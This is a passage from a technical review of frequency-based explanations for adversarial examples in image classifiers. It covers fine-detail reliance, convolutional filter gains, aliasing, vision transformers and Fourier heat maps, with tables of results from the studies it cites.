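| ViT Tiny | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| GPT | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| GPT | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| GPT | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

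Removing the largest activations brought boundaries closer and made predictions easier to change, while removing random ones had little effect. In Pythia 1.4B, robustness also rose during training as massive activations appeared and local complexity fell.

This is the strongest support so far for a link between nearby boundaries and vulnerability, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the boundaries. Accuracy fell sharply too, so the intervention damaged the networks in other ways. Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which rescale each hidden vector to a standard size. One enormous value makes such a layer shrink all the others, which reduces the slope of the network's output. Setting that value to zero would increase both the slope and the number of nearby boundaries. Fahradyan and colleagues' theory leaves out normalisation, so it can't separate the two effects.

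Goodfellow and colleagues saw something similar in 2014. When they trained networks against attacks on the hidden layers, the hidden activations grew very large, so the perturbations became small by comparison.

### Smoother networks under attack

In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) found that smoothing a network's sharp folds doesn't always make it harder to attack, as it should if the folds were the main weakness. They worked with CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. In some of the image networks, they replaced the ReLUs with a version whose corner they could round off. In CLIP's transformers, they rescaled the normalisation layers instead.

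They measured simplicity in terms of image frequency, by gradually replacing either the coarse or the fine detail of one image with that of another and recording how much the scores changed. In one CLIP network, rounding the corners reduced the sensitivity to fine detail from 2.06 to 1.33, but reduced the sensitivity to coarse detail only from 3.28 to 3.22.

After further training on particular tasks, the more complex models better resisted direct attacks such as PGD. The simpler models did better against adversarial examples made for other models and on images that differed from the training data. The result for direct attacks counts against the idea that removing fast variation is enough to protect a network. But it may exaggerate the robustness of the complex models, because a rougher function gives an attacker less reliable gradients to follow. Their weaker performance against examples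 made for other models is consistent with this explanation.

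## The view that networks rely on fine image detail

From here on, "frequency" means image frequency, not response frequency. On this view, adversarial examples exist because networks learn to use fine patterns in photographs that people barely see but that help predict the label. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, visible or not. An attacker can then change the network's answer by altering these patterns, without visibly changing the picture.

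### Filtered copies of the same pictures

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, asked how networks that are easy to fool can still label new images accurately. They suspected that training and test photographs share superficial statistics, so a network can do well on both without learning what the objects look like. To test this, they changed the Fourier statistics of images but kept the objects recognisable.

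One of their filters removed all components beyond a certain distance from zero frequency, where a component at distance $r$ completes $r$ cycles across the image. For the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10, they set the distance to 11, which keeps 377 of the 1,024 coefficients in each colour channel. The other deleted each coefficient with a probability of 10%, and deleted the same ones from every image. They trained a 200-layer network on each version of the images and tested each network on every version.

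| Training images | Error on originals | Error on low-frequency images | Error on randomly filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-frequency | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The network trained on images without fine detail made only about one percentage point more errors on the originals than the network trained on the originals. Fine detail is therefore barely needed for this task. But the network trained on the originals made more than four times as many errors when the detail was filtered out of the test images. Part of that increase may come from the filter, which leaves visible artefacts that were not in the network's training images.

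On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, a much stricter filter raised the error from 1.9% to 8.3%. Depth made little difference. When trained on the original CIFAR-10 images, a 92-layer network had a gap of 20 points between its best and worst test sets, and the 200-layer network had a gap of 18. Training on all three versions closed most of the gap, but Jo and Bengio doubt that it taught the network anything more abstract. They did not test their networks with adversarial attacks, so the link to adversarial examples remained a conjecture.

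### When fine detail decides the label

Wang and colleagues split each image in the same way but kept both parts. The low-frequency part contains every component within a distance $r$ of zero frequency, and the high-frequency part contains the rest. For CIFAR-10 they set $r$ to 4, 8, 12 and 16, so the low-frequency part contains about 5%, 19%, 43% and 78% of the components.

With $r=12$, Wang and colleagues show eight test images for which a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, correctly labelled both the original and the high-frequency part, in which a person can hardly see anything. The network mislabelled the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original.

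They derive a conflict between accuracy and robustness from such cases. If the network gives an image $x$ and its low-frequency part $x_l$ different labels, at least one label is wrong. The network therefore can't both classify $x$ correctly and be robust to changes as large as the distance between $x$ and $x_l$.

That distance is larger than most attacks allow. Jo and Bengio cite measurements in which the energy of photographs (the squared size of their Fourier coefficients) falls roughly as $1/r^2$. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image follows this law and its pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2. Then about 12% of its energy, excluding the mean brightness, lies beyond $r = 12$. Removing that part changes the pixels by a root-mean-square of about 18 brightness steps out of 255, more than twice the common attack limit of 8. A smaller change to the fine detail might also flip the label, but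 the argument doesn't prove it.

The eight images don't show how common such cases are, but Lin, Gao and Sang (2022) give an indication in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*. They trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested it on images that contained only the components beyond a given distance. It correctly labelled 43.2% of the test images beyond distance 10, 27.2% beyond 12 and 10.5% beyond 16. Guessing would give 10%. Fine detail therefore carries information about the label, but in their network it could have been enough at $r=12$ for only about a quarter of the images. They conclude that networks use high frequencies much less than low and middle ones.

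Results for object detection are similar. Wang and colleagues tested a detector using a measure that combines finding objects and naming them. The detector scored 35.6% on ordinary photographs, 27.5% on their low-frequency parts and 10.7% on their high-frequency parts, with the split at distance 128.

### Which part networks learn first

Wang and colleagues also tracked how networks use the two parts during training. They trained one ResNet-18 on the correct CIFAR-10 labels and another on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. The second needed 300 passes through the data instead of 100 to reach a similar training accuracy. They tested both networks throughout on low-frequency versions of the training images. After one pass, the first network correctly classified about 40% of the images that kept only frequencies up to distance 4. The second learned almost nothing from images that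 coarse, and seemed to treat low and high frequencies alike.

The thesis *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* reports that three other networks showed a related effect, drawing more evenly on all frequencies as the number of wrong labels increased.

Wang and colleagues conjecture that networks learn coarse patterns first because these patterns predict the labels of new images better and therefore reduce the error fastest. To test this, they trained networks on only one part of each image and measured accuracy on ordinary test images.

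| Split at distance | Trained on the low part | Trained on the high part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Every network reached at least 93% accuracy on its own training images. However, the comparison is biased against fine detail because ordinary test images consist mostly of coarse content, which the networks in the last column had never seen and could not have learned to ignore. Their near-chance accuracy therefore doesn't show that fine detail can't predict the label, and the 43.2% accuracy that Lin, Gao and Sang measured on high-frequency parts suggests that it can.

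Lin, Gao and Sang also found evidence for a different cause of the learning order. They made two versions of CIFAR-10 with added high-frequency detail, which was much the same for every class in one version and different for each class in the other. They then trained a network on each version and tracked which image frequencies most influenced its error. In the first few passes through the data, the pattern of influence in both networks matched the spectrum of their training images. Early in training, the strength of a pattern therefore seems to matter more than how well it predicts the label. This agrees with He and colleagues' view that networks learn the dominant frequencies in the data first.

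On components beyond distance 10, the network with class-specific detail reached 79.0%, compared with 20.4% for the one with shared detail. So networks pick up fine patterns when these reliably indicate the class, as the view requires.

### Smooth filters and robustness

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. By the convolution theorem, this multiplies the image's Fourier transform by the filter's. A filter whose neighbouring weights are similar has little high-frequency content, so it passes on little fine detail. This reasoning applies directly only to the first layer, since later layers don't receive the image.

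When Wang and colleagues compared first-layer filters, those of an adversarially trained network (one trained on attacked images) looked smoother than those of an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network was also less affected by components beyond distances 12 and 16. They then asked whether smoothing alone would help, and changed each weight in the trained filters to

$$w_{i,j}+\rho\sum_{(h,k)}w_{h,k},$$

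where the sum runs over the eight neighbouring weights and $\rho$ sets the strength. Beyond the edge of the filter they repeated the edge values. For a 3 × 3 filter with $\rho=1$, one can work out the effect exactly: the smoothed filter responds nine times as strongly to uniform brightness as to a one-pixel checkerboard of the same amplitude.

The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack and under PGD. The three limits correspond to about 8, 15 and 23 brightness steps.

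| Network | No attack | PGD, 0.03 | PGD, 0.06 | PGD, 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, smoothed ($\rho=1$) | 63.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 40.3% | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| Adversarially trained, smoothed ($\rho=1$) | 63.8% | 33.7% | 17.5% | 13.1% |

Smoothing lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on clean images by 22.5 points and raised its accuracy under attack by about 8 points. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy less and raised accuracy under attack by 40 points at the smallest limit. Smooth filters can therefore account for only a small part of what adversarial training achieves, and Wang and colleagues note that networks with smooth filters aren't always robust.

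The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness either. With $\rho=1$, the rule also makes each filter's response to uniform brightness nine times as large, and the later layers had not been trained on such inputs. This may explain some of the lost accuracy.

### Why fine detail is fragile

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024), in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, explain the fragility of fine detail by its low energy. The work is also a chapter of the thesis on Lipschitz continuity. They define a signal-to-noise ratio for each frequency,

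$$\mathrm{SNR}(r)=\frac{E_r(x)}{E_r(\Delta x)},$$

where $E_r$ is the average energy at distance $r$ from zero frequency, $x$ is the image and $\Delta x$ is the perturbation. The image's energy falls steeply with frequency. Random pixel noise has the same energy at every frequency, so the ratio falls just as steeply.

The table uses the earlier 32 × 32 image, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and energy proportional to $1/r^2$, and two perturbations spread evenly over all frequencies. One perturbation has 10% of the image's energy (again excluding the mean), or about 16 brightness steps per pixel. The other has 8 steps per pixel, or about 2.5% of the energy.

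| Distance $r$ | Pixels per cycle | SNR at 16 steps | SNR at 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 495 | 2,011 |
| 4 | 8 | 31 | 126 |
| 8 | 4 | 7.7 | 31 |
| 16 | 2 | 1.9 | 7.9 |
| 22.6 (checkerboard) | 2 in each direction | 1.0 | 3.9 |

Noise overwhelms the finest patterns first, and the larger perturbation only just matches the image's energy in them. At the common limit of 8 steps, though, even the image's checkerboard component has about four times the energy of the noise, so ordinary noise of this size doesn't erase the finest patterns. An attacker could still concentrate the perturbation on them.

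Luo and colleagues measured the ratio for four kinds of corruption and four attacks, including FGSM and PGD, all with 10% of the image's energy. The ratio fell with frequency roughly as a power law in these cases too.

However, an attack only needs to change the network's score, not erase a pattern, and weak patterns make this easier. In the example, the amplitude at distance 16 is a sixteenth of that at distance 1, so the finer pattern needs a weight 16 times as large to contribute equally to a linear score. A perturbation of a given size then changes the score 16 times as much in the finer pattern as in the coarser one.

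Measurements in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* fit this reasoning. A small convolutional network trained only on the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 had larger gradients than one trained only on the low frequencies. In a second series, the training images kept more and more of their high frequencies, and the steepest slope measured on 500 validation images tended to rise. A steeper slope makes a network easier to fool only if the top score's lead over the other scores doesn't grow in proportion, and these measurements don't include that lead.

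Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's hidden values to a standard range during training, may have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that it brings weak high-frequency signals up to the level of strong ones. In their tests, it helped networks pick up more information from both the low- and high-frequency parts of the image. When they trained networks on the low-frequency parts alone, it helped less as they removed more detail.

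The thesis also describes a direct test of robustness, in which a ResNet-18 was trained separately on three versions of STL10, another photograph collection: the full images, the frequencies below 0.3 on a normalised scale, and the frequencies above 0.3. In the filtered versions, the missing frequencies were replaced with matching ones from other training images, so the replacements carried no reliable information about the label. All three networks fitted their training images well. The high-frequency network did poorly on new images, while the low-frequency one did better and also withstood noise better.

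This test used random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the result confirms the signal-to-noise argument for random noise but provides little evidence about adversarial attacks. A later section covers related experiments by Yin and colleagues with filtered training images.

Coarse patterns can be vulnerable even when their signal-to-noise ratio is high. Suppose a classifier labels an image "bright" when its mean brightness exceeds 0.5. If an image has a mean of 0.505, darkening every pixel by 0.01, less than three brightness steps, changes the label, even though the mean brightness has about 2,550 times the energy of that change. The ratio compares the perturbation with the pattern's full strength, but an attacker only has to overcome the margin between that strength and the decision threshold. The thesis acknowledges that low-frequency attacks can fool networks.

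### Changing what networks rely on

If relying on fine detail makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, networks that rely on it less should be more robust. The thesis scores trained networks on their use of low frequencies. It divides the frequencies into eight bands and measures how much each band adds to correct predictions, averaged over all combinations of the other bands. Networks that scored higher, meaning they used low frequencies more, changed their predictions less under FGSM and PGD attacks. But the score depends on how heavily the lower bands are weighted, and the weighting was chosen because it gave the best correlation with robustness. The attack perturbations were also three to six times the common size limit.

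The frequencies that matter differ between kinds of network. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) finds that the middle and high frequencies of adversarial examples cause errors in convolutional networks, while the low and middle frequencies cause them in transformers. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) finds that, in two models that process both images and text, random noise lowers accuracy most at the frequencies to which the model is most sensitive. Both results suggest that a network is vulnerable at the frequencies it uses, whether or not these are high.

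Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, did more than measure correlations. They began with several control networks and networks trained to match human brain activity in one of seven visual areas, which makes them more robust. To estimate which frequencies each network relied on, they measured how the energy of its PGD perturbations was distributed across frequency bands. Networks with a smaller share of this energy between 56 and 112 cycles per image were more robust (a rank correlation of −0.81). Robustness rose with the share below 3.5 cycles (0.87) and between 28 and 56 cycles (0.98), the band on which human object recognition depends most. But it fell with the share between 7 and 14 cycles, so robustness doesn't simply increase with reliance on low frequencies.

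Shao and colleagues then steered new networks towards particular frequency bands by scrambling the phases outside the chosen band in 30% or 50% of the training images, which destroys the shapes and edges at the scrambled frequencies. Steering networks towards the 28-to-56-cycle band did not make them more robust and sometimes made them less robust. Steering them towards low frequencies helped only modestly, although it shifted their reliance much further than training on brain activity had. They conclude that the shift away from fine detail probably accompanies more human-like representations rather than being the main reason for their robustness.

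## The view that convolution determines the vulnerable frequencies

Tsuzuku and Sato argue that convolution makes an image network sensitive to particular waves of brightness, whatever the picture shows. Frequency still means image frequency in this section, and the last part connects it with response frequency.

### Why a stack of filters favours a single wave

Take a greyscale image one pixel high and join its ends, so that its $N$ pixels form a ring. A filter with weights $w_j$ turns the brightness values $x_p$ into $y_p=\sum_j w_jx_{p+j}$. If the input is the wave $e^{itp}$, the output is

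$$\sum_j w_j\,e^{it(p+j)}=g(t)\,e^{itp},\qquad g(t)=\sum_j w_j\,e^{itj}.$$

The filter keeps the wave's frequency $t$ and multiplies its amplitude by the gain $|g(t)|$. In matrix terms, the discrete Fourier transform diagonalises the convolution.

Every input is a sum of $N$ such waves, which are orthogonal. The ratio of output energy to input energy is therefore a weighted average of $|g(t)|^2$, with each wave weighted by its share of the input's energy. An average can't exceed its largest term, so no input of a given L2 norm produces a larger output than the single wave with the highest gain. Each additional filter multiplies a wave's gain by the filter's own gain at that frequency, so the result holds for a stack of any depth.

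The filter $[1,-1]$ subtracts from each pixel the value of its neighbour. Its gain is $|1-e^{it}|=2|\sin(t/2)|$. The filter $[1,2,1]/4$ blurs the image slightly, with a gain of $(1+\cos t)/2=\cos^2(t/2)$.

| Pattern | Gain of $[1,-1]$ | Gain of $[1,2,1]/4$ | Gain of both in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wave of 6 pixels | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wave of 4 pixels | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
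| Wave of 3 pixels | 1.73 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Alternating pixels | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The first filter responds most to the alternating pattern and the second to a constant. On a ring of 12 pixels, the two together respond most to the six-pixel wave. So convolution makes a network most sensitive to some frequency, but the weights determine which one.

Tsuzuku and Sato prove the result for two-dimensional images with several colour channels, where the most amplified input is a single wave in a fixed mix of colours. The result also holds for networks with normalisation layers and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In a linear network, the wave also shifts the hidden values by the same amount on every image. They use this to explain universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that change a network's prediction on a large share of images.

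However, the proof concerns the size of the hidden values, not the class scores. Many networks average their last hidden values over all positions, which removes every wave except the constant one. The output of a purely linear stack that ended this way would depend only on overall brightness. With ReLUs, finer patterns can also affect the output. For example, a network that applies $[1,-1]$ to a uniform image, then a ReLU, then the average outputs zero. Adding $\varepsilon$ and subtracting $\varepsilon$ on alternate pixels produces differences of $2\varepsilon$ and $-2\varepsilon$. The ReLU keeps only the positive differences, so the output rises to $\varepsilon$, the largest value that any change within the same L-infinity limit can produce.

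### Single waves against real networks

Since real networks aren't linear, Tsuzuku and Sato tested the prediction by adding the same wave to every test image. Their attack tries different frequencies and keeps the one that changes the most predictions, so it needs only the network's predicted labels. The table gives the share of predictions changed by the attack and by random noise under an L-infinity limit of 10/255. The test images come from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

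| Network | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, one wave | CIFAR-100, noise | CIFAR-100, one wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 5.0% | 63.3% | 13.0% | 83.4% |
| Wide ResNet | 8.1% | 82.3% | 26.4% | 93.7% |
| VGG | 6.8% | 72.2% | 25.9% | 95.8% |
| DenseNet | 5.4% | 50.7% | 22.5% | 72.3% |

Across four ImageNet networks, the same wave changed 35% to 50% of predictions at a magnitude of 10/255, compared with 8% to 12% for noise. Universal perturbations from earlier work, which required training data and access to a model, changed 45% to 65%.

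Changing a single pixel as far as possible had almost no effect on any network. On CIFAR-10 such a change has an L2 norm of at most 1.7, about the same as the wave's 1.5, so the wave's greater effect there doesn't come from a larger norm. On MNIST, though, the wave changed fewer than 1% of predictions in three of the four networks, even at 30/255, and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it changed none of VGG's predictions.

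To separate the effect of the network's design from that of the data, Tsuzuku and Sato trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers on the same images. On most datasets, no wave affected it nearly as much as the convolutional networks were affected. The sensitive waves of convolutional networks also came in clusters of similar frequencies. Small filters would cause this, because the gain of a filter with only three weights changes slowly with $t$.

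The ImageNet networks were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, where the earlier universal perturbations also had much of their energy, and were robust to the highest frequencies. On the smaller datasets, FGSM perturbations were concentrated in the frequencies to which each network was sensitive. Tsuzuku and Sato therefore reject the common belief that adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency.

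### Small filters and fine detail

In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue that small filters bias networks towards fine patterns, and that adversarial perturbations share this bias. A later version of the work, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), adds more datasets and networks.

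The argument starts from implicit bias. Many settings of a large network's weights fit the training data equally well, and the design of the network affects which of them training reaches. A linear network computes a score $\beta\cdot x$, where $\beta$ has the shape of an image. Gunasekar and colleagues had proved that training $L$ fully connected layers leads to the $\beta$ with the smallest L2 norm. With $L$ convolutional layers whose filters are as wide as the image, training instead favours a small value of

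$$\sum_t|\hat\beta(t)|^{2/L},$$

which for deeper networks means a $\beta$ made of few frequencies. The theorem doesn't determine whether those frequencies are high or low.

Filter size matters because the uncertainty principle prevents a pattern from being narrow in both space and frequency. For a filter with $n$ weights, $|g(t)|^2$ averages $\sum_j w_j^2$ over all frequencies and never exceeds $n\sum_j w_j^2$. The filter can therefore put at most a share $nq$ of its energy into a fraction $q$ of the frequencies. A filter with three weights can put at most 30% of its energy into the lowest tenth of the frequencies, but for a filter 31 pixels wide the bound exceeds 100% and so sets no limit.

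This forces a small filter to respond to a broad range of frequencies, but not to respond more strongly to high ones. For example, $[1,2,1]/4$ responds most strongly to low frequencies. Stacking filters can also narrow the range. Ortega Caro and colleagues try to extend the argument to stacks by claiming that a stack's low-frequency share is at most the product of its filters' shares. Their proof correctly bounds the stack's low-frequency content, but then divides by the product of the filters' total norms, which can exceed the stack's total norm. On a long ring, $[1,2,1]/4$ has 60% of its energy in the lowest quarter of frequencies. The claimed inequality would limit two copies applied in sequence to 36%, but they have 75%. The case for deep networks therefore depends on experiments.

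In the most informative experiment, Ortega Caro and colleagues added a faint pattern to CIFAR-10 training and test images. Each class had its own pattern, confined to a low, middle or high band of frequencies, so the pattern indicated the correct label. The table shows the test accuracy of linear networks with three hidden layers.

| Linear network | No clue | Middle-frequency clue | High-frequency clue |
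|---|---|---|---|
| Small filters, same weights everywhere | 42.5% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Small filters, separate weights at each position | 42.2% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Image-wide filters | 40.1% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Fully connected | 41% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

All four networks reached 100% with a low-frequency clue. The fully connected network can compute any function that the first network can, so the difference must come from training. Small filters alone weren't enough, because the network also had to use the same weights at every position. Depth also mattered, since the first network reached only 50.0% and 53.6% with one hidden layer.

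Caro and colleagues then measured the frequency below which half of a perturbation's energy lies. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, this frequency was higher for networks with small shared filters than for those with image-wide filters or unshared weights. The results differed on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and Caro and colleagues attribute this to a lack of useful fine detail. A network's design thus seems to determine how readily it uses fine patterns already in the data.

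Ortega Caro and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-18 at successive stages of training on CIFAR-10. The adversarial perturbations were large and low in frequency early on. They became smaller and higher in frequency as training continued, apart from an increase in size after about 20 passes through the data, when the training step size was reset. Ortega Caro and colleagues relate these changes to spectral bias, but spectral bias concerns response frequency. The weakness of fine patterns in photographs could explain both changes more directly, since networks tend to learn weak patterns later and need larger weights to use them.

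None of these differences in frequency protected a network from attack. PGD with a limit of 8/255 fooled every design that Ortega Caro and colleagues tested, including the fully connected ones, at least 99.7% of the time.

### Patterns that change frequency inside the network

Convolutional networks also shrink their hidden images from layer to layer, often by using a stride of 2, which keeps only every second pixel in each direction. On a ring, waves with frequencies $t$ and $t+\pi$ have the same values at every even position, so they become identical once the odd positions are removed. This effect, called aliasing, turns an alternating pattern, the finest possible, into a constant.

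Tsuzuku and Sato's theorem changes with stride $s$, because the most amplified input can then combine all the waves that become identical, up to $s^2$ of them in two dimensions. In an extreme case, the filter $[1,-1]$ with stride 2 takes the difference between the pixels in each separate pair, so every input with opposite values within each pair gets the same gain, $\sqrt2$. An attacker can vary those values freely from pair to pair.

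Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, build an attack from this filter. On the ring, the attack adds $\varepsilon(-1)^pz_p$ to the image, where $z_p$ is a smooth pattern. The addition looks like faint, fine texture. The filter turns it into $\varepsilon(-1)^p(z_p+z_{p+1})$. At the even positions this is nearly $2\varepsilon z_p$, so the smooth pattern that was hidden in the input appears there at twice its original strength.

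Blurring before each reduction in size prevents this aliasing, and the filter $[1,2,1]/4$ removes the alternating pattern completely. A network could learn such a blur, but Ribeiro and Schön (2021) found in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* that a trained image classifier still had aliasing in its intermediate layers. ReLUs also cause aliasing, because the corner they put into a smooth wave contains frequencies too high for the pixel grid to represent.

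Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba added blurs throughout their networks and modified the ReLUs to switch off at most 40% of the values in each channel. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD.

| Network | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Input blurred once | 90.8% | 29.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Anti-aliased throughout | 87.4% | 61.7% | 25.7% | 5.7% |
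| Adversarially trained | 83.6% | 74.7% | 63.9% | 42.1% |
| Adversarially trained, first two blocks anti-aliased | 83.0% | 74.2% | 62.6% | 39.5% |

Anti-aliasing helped far more than blurring the input, so the benefit didn't come only from removing fine detail. Most of the benefit disappeared at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Reduced aliasing may not account for the whole gain, because the modified ReLUs also make the network more nearly linear, and the blurs alone did much less on this network. Under L2 attacks, adding anti-aliasing to adversarial training did raise accuracy, from 22.3% to 38.3% at the largest limit.

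Two studies also link aliasing to vulnerability. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) reports that aliasing increases when networks trained on FGSM examples undergo catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to stronger attacks. In *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, Grabinski and Keuper (2023) found that downsampling feature maps with less aliasing made networks more robust without adversarial training, at similar accuracy on ordinary images. Aliasing therefore seems to contribute to vulnerability, but less than whatever adversarial training corrects.

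### Comparisons with vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each into a list of numbers, and mixes information between patches through self-attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the image. If small shared filters cause a preference for fine patterns, that preference should be weaker in transformers. Another reason to expect this is an earlier argument, cited in *Beyond Compression* (2026), that self-attention progressively weakens high frequencies with depth.

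Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-10 to about 80% accuracy and compared them with a ResNet-18 of similar accuracy. Adversarial perturbations against the transformers had more energy at low frequencies, especially when the patches were large. A transformer still applies the same weights to every patch, which amounts to a convolution with a stride as long as the patch. Giving each patch its own weights lowered the frequencies of the perturbations further. Among ImageNet networks, they found that perturbations had the highest frequencies for purely convolutional designs and intermediate frequencies for hybrids.

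*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* removed the high frequencies from adversarial examples and gradually restored them. The accuracy of convolutional networks rose to about 40%, then fell to zero as the higher frequencies returned. With only low frequencies present, these networks were almost as accurate on adversarial images as on ordinary ones, while transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on the adversarial images.

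The usual attacks may therefore make transformers look safer than they are. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, compared attacks that change an image's pixel values with attacks that change the phases of its Fourier components, which determine where the waves' crests lie. At equal image quality, pixel attacks worked best against ResNets and phase attacks against most of the transformers. Where attacks succeeded often, transformers were at least as robust as ResNets to pixel attacks but more vulnerable to phase attacks. Restricting the phase attack to the highest frequencies made it stronger against a ResNet-50 and weaker against a transformer.

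Recent studies disagree about whether transformers or convolutional networks are more robust overall. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* finds that transformers generally resist perturbations better and rely more on low frequencies. But *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) points out that early claims of this kind were often based on comparing large transformers, trained on far more data, with smaller convolutional networks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reviews studies that found no inherent advantage for transformers when both kinds of network receive the same training.

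Filter size may matter more than the choice between convolution and attention. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, found that a convolutional network with 31 × 31 filters consistently withstood FGSM and PGD better than a transformer and a ResNet. This fits the argument about small filters, although the networks also differed in other ways. Aliasing occurs in transformers as well as convolutional networks. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) removed it from a transformer's patch processing and activation functions.

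Training can also change which frequencies are vulnerable, even if the network's design stays the same. Kim and colleagues tested a transformer, DeiT-S, that had learned partly by copying a convolutional network. Like ResNets, it was most vulnerable to pixel changes, while a version trained without copying was more vulnerable to phase changes, like the other transformers. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation*, adversarial training had the opposite effect on convolutional networks, moving their weak points from middle and high frequencies to low and middle ones.

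### An image for every response frequency

A response frequency $\mathbf k$ has one component per pixel, so it can be drawn as an image, which has its own image frequencies. The length of $\mathbf k$ determines how fast the network's output oscillates. The two classifiers in the first section differ in both the length of $\mathbf k$ and its image frequencies. For the checkerboard classifier in its sine form, $\mathbf k$ is a faint checkerboard of length 1/16, while for the classifier that oscillates with mean brightness, it is a uniform grey image of length 9.8.

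In a convolutional ReLU network, the filters connect the two frequencies. This follows from the formulas above but is not a published finding. A first-layer unit at position $p$ computes $\max(0,\mathbf w_p\cdot\mathbf x+b)$, where $\mathbf w_p$ is the filter placed at $p$ in an otherwise empty image. The unit switches on at a boundary perpendicular to $\mathbf w_p$. A network's spectrum decays slowest along the normals to such boundaries, so some of the directions of slowest decay are multiples of $\mathbf w_p$. Drawn as images, these directions are copies of the filter, and their image spectrum has magnitude $|g(t)|$ for every $p$. The filter $[1,-1]$ gives directions dominated by fine patterns, and $[1,2,1]/4$ gives ones dominated by coarse patterns.

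Units in later layers receive the image only through the first layer, so the normals to their boundaries are sums of shifted first-layer filters. If every first-layer filter has zero gain at some image frequency, none of these normals contains a wave of that frequency, and adding such a wave to an image can't change the network's output.

The gain also affects how quickly an attack reaches the first-layer boundaries. A response frequency $\mathbf k$ becomes $\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf v$ along a line in direction $\mathbf v$. If $\mathbf v$ is a wave of image frequency $t$ and $\mathbf k$ is a multiple of $\mathbf w_p$, this product is at most a constant times $|g(t)|$. For example, an alternating change of 0.01 moves the input of every $[1,-1]$ unit by 0.02 but doesn't change the input of any $[1,2,1]/4$ unit. Brightening all pixels by 0.01 moves the input of every $[1,2,1]/4$ unit by 0.01 and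 has no effect on the $[1,-1]$ units. Waves with a high gain therefore tend to cross more first-layer boundaries per step, although an attack on a linear network can succeed without crossing any.

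## The view that data and training determine the vulnerable frequencies

On this view, a network becomes sensitive to whichever image frequencies helped it predict the labels of its training images. Changing the training images or the training method should therefore change which frequencies the network is sensitive to, even if its design stays the same. Yin and colleagues came to this view while trying to explain why training that protects a network against one kind of image damage often makes it worse at handling another.

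### Fourier heat maps

To find out which frequencies a network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to its test images and recorded the errors. Let $U_{i,j}$ be a pattern of stripes with an L2 norm of 1, whose Fourier transform is zero except at the frequency $(i,j)$ and its mirror image. The altered version of an image $X$ is

$$\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

where $r$ is +1 or −1 at random and $v$ sets the strength of the wave. A Fourier heat map plots the network's error rate at each $(i,j)$, with the lowest frequencies in the centre. Tsuzuku and Sato's attack keeps only the most damaging wave, whereas a heat map shows the effect of every wave.

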